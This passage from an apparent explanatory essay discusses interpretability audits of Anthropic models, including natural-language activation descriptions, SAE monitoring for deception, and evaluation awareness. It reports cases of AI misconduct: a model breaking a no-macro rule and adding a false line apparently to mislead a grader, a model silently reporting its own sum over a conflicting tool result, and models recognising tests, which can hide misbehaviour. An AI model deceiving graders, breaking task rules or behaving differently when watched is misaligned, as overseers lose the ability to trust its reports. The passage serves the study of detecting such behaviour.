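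This is possible because a false description can still contain useful information. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, and an NLA that started from descriptions of only the end of the text still explained 67% of the variance. The reconstructor may also learn which false statements tend to go with which texts. Training did remove useless material. When Claude ended every description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 steps.

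The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 produced much more truthful descriptions than either of these, so the 99.3% figure doesn't apply to it. But the experiment shows that accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that a description is true, just as it is poor evidence that an SAE has found the real features.

### Audits of released models

Anthropic now examines new models' internals when it tests them before release. In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, the model worked out that a sum came to 491, then ran a calculation tool that the testers had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had relied on the answer it calculated before running the tool. They referred to deception only as the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. Tracing the influence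 of SAE latents confirmed that the earlier answer had affected the model's response more than the tool's result had.

Anthropic also used evidence from the model's internals in its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of that assessment, an automated system sampled transcripts from the model's training and monitored SAE latents for deception, cheating on tasks, distress and awareness of being tested. *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion summary, lists latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The assessors also estimated which of the active latents had affected the model's output.

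Much of this work concerns models' awareness of being tested, which can hide misbehaviour. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer and declined, without mentioning any suspicion that it was being tested. But the NLA's description of one activation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic found signs of such awareness on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

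These percentages are useful only for comparisons. The researchers counted a transcript if even one of 50 sampled tokens had a description that mentioned a test. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning one by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would be counted wrongly. The method can also miss awareness that the model expresses openly. On the blackmail test, the model openly mentioned being tested in more transcripts than the method flagged.

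By November 2026, Anthropic was using an AI investigator with interpretability tools to review transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2. A second model then scored how strongly the internal evidence connected the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43% of transcripts received a score indicating such a connection, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Researchers could investigate what the model would have done without that awareness by suppressing it and repeating the test, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

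None of these audits started from a library of primitives or from circuits that researchers already knew the model used for several tasks, and no published audit of a released model seems to have done so. The closest is probably the rigged calculation, where researchers traced how an earlier answer competed with a later one. They had to work this out from one transcript, whereas an auditor with a library could have recognised the competition from other tasks and predicted when the model would ignore a tool.

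### Planted and natural deception

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than deception that develops during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training changes only a small, understandable part of a model's representations. Documents that describe a behaviour also give the model words for it, which an auditor can draw out. Automated text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents, with the milder training against confession. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on models trained on demonstrations, with the stricter training.

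Planted behaviours can also be harder to find, because researchers train the models not to reveal them when questioned. A model that developed a bad behaviour without such training might reveal it when asked. So the success rates don't set a reliable upper or lower limit on how often audits would find behaviours that arise naturally. Many of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery or increasing enthusiasm, also aren't deception in any strong sense.

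A natural example appeared during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for one task forbade macros, a kind of shortcut in code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's descriptions presented the added line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning. This behavior is much closer to what auditors want to catch than a planted trait such as a love of chocolate. But anyone who read the script could have seen that the line was false, so the internal evidence was needed only to identify the motive. Nobody knows how often these tools would catch a similar deception that left no visible trace.
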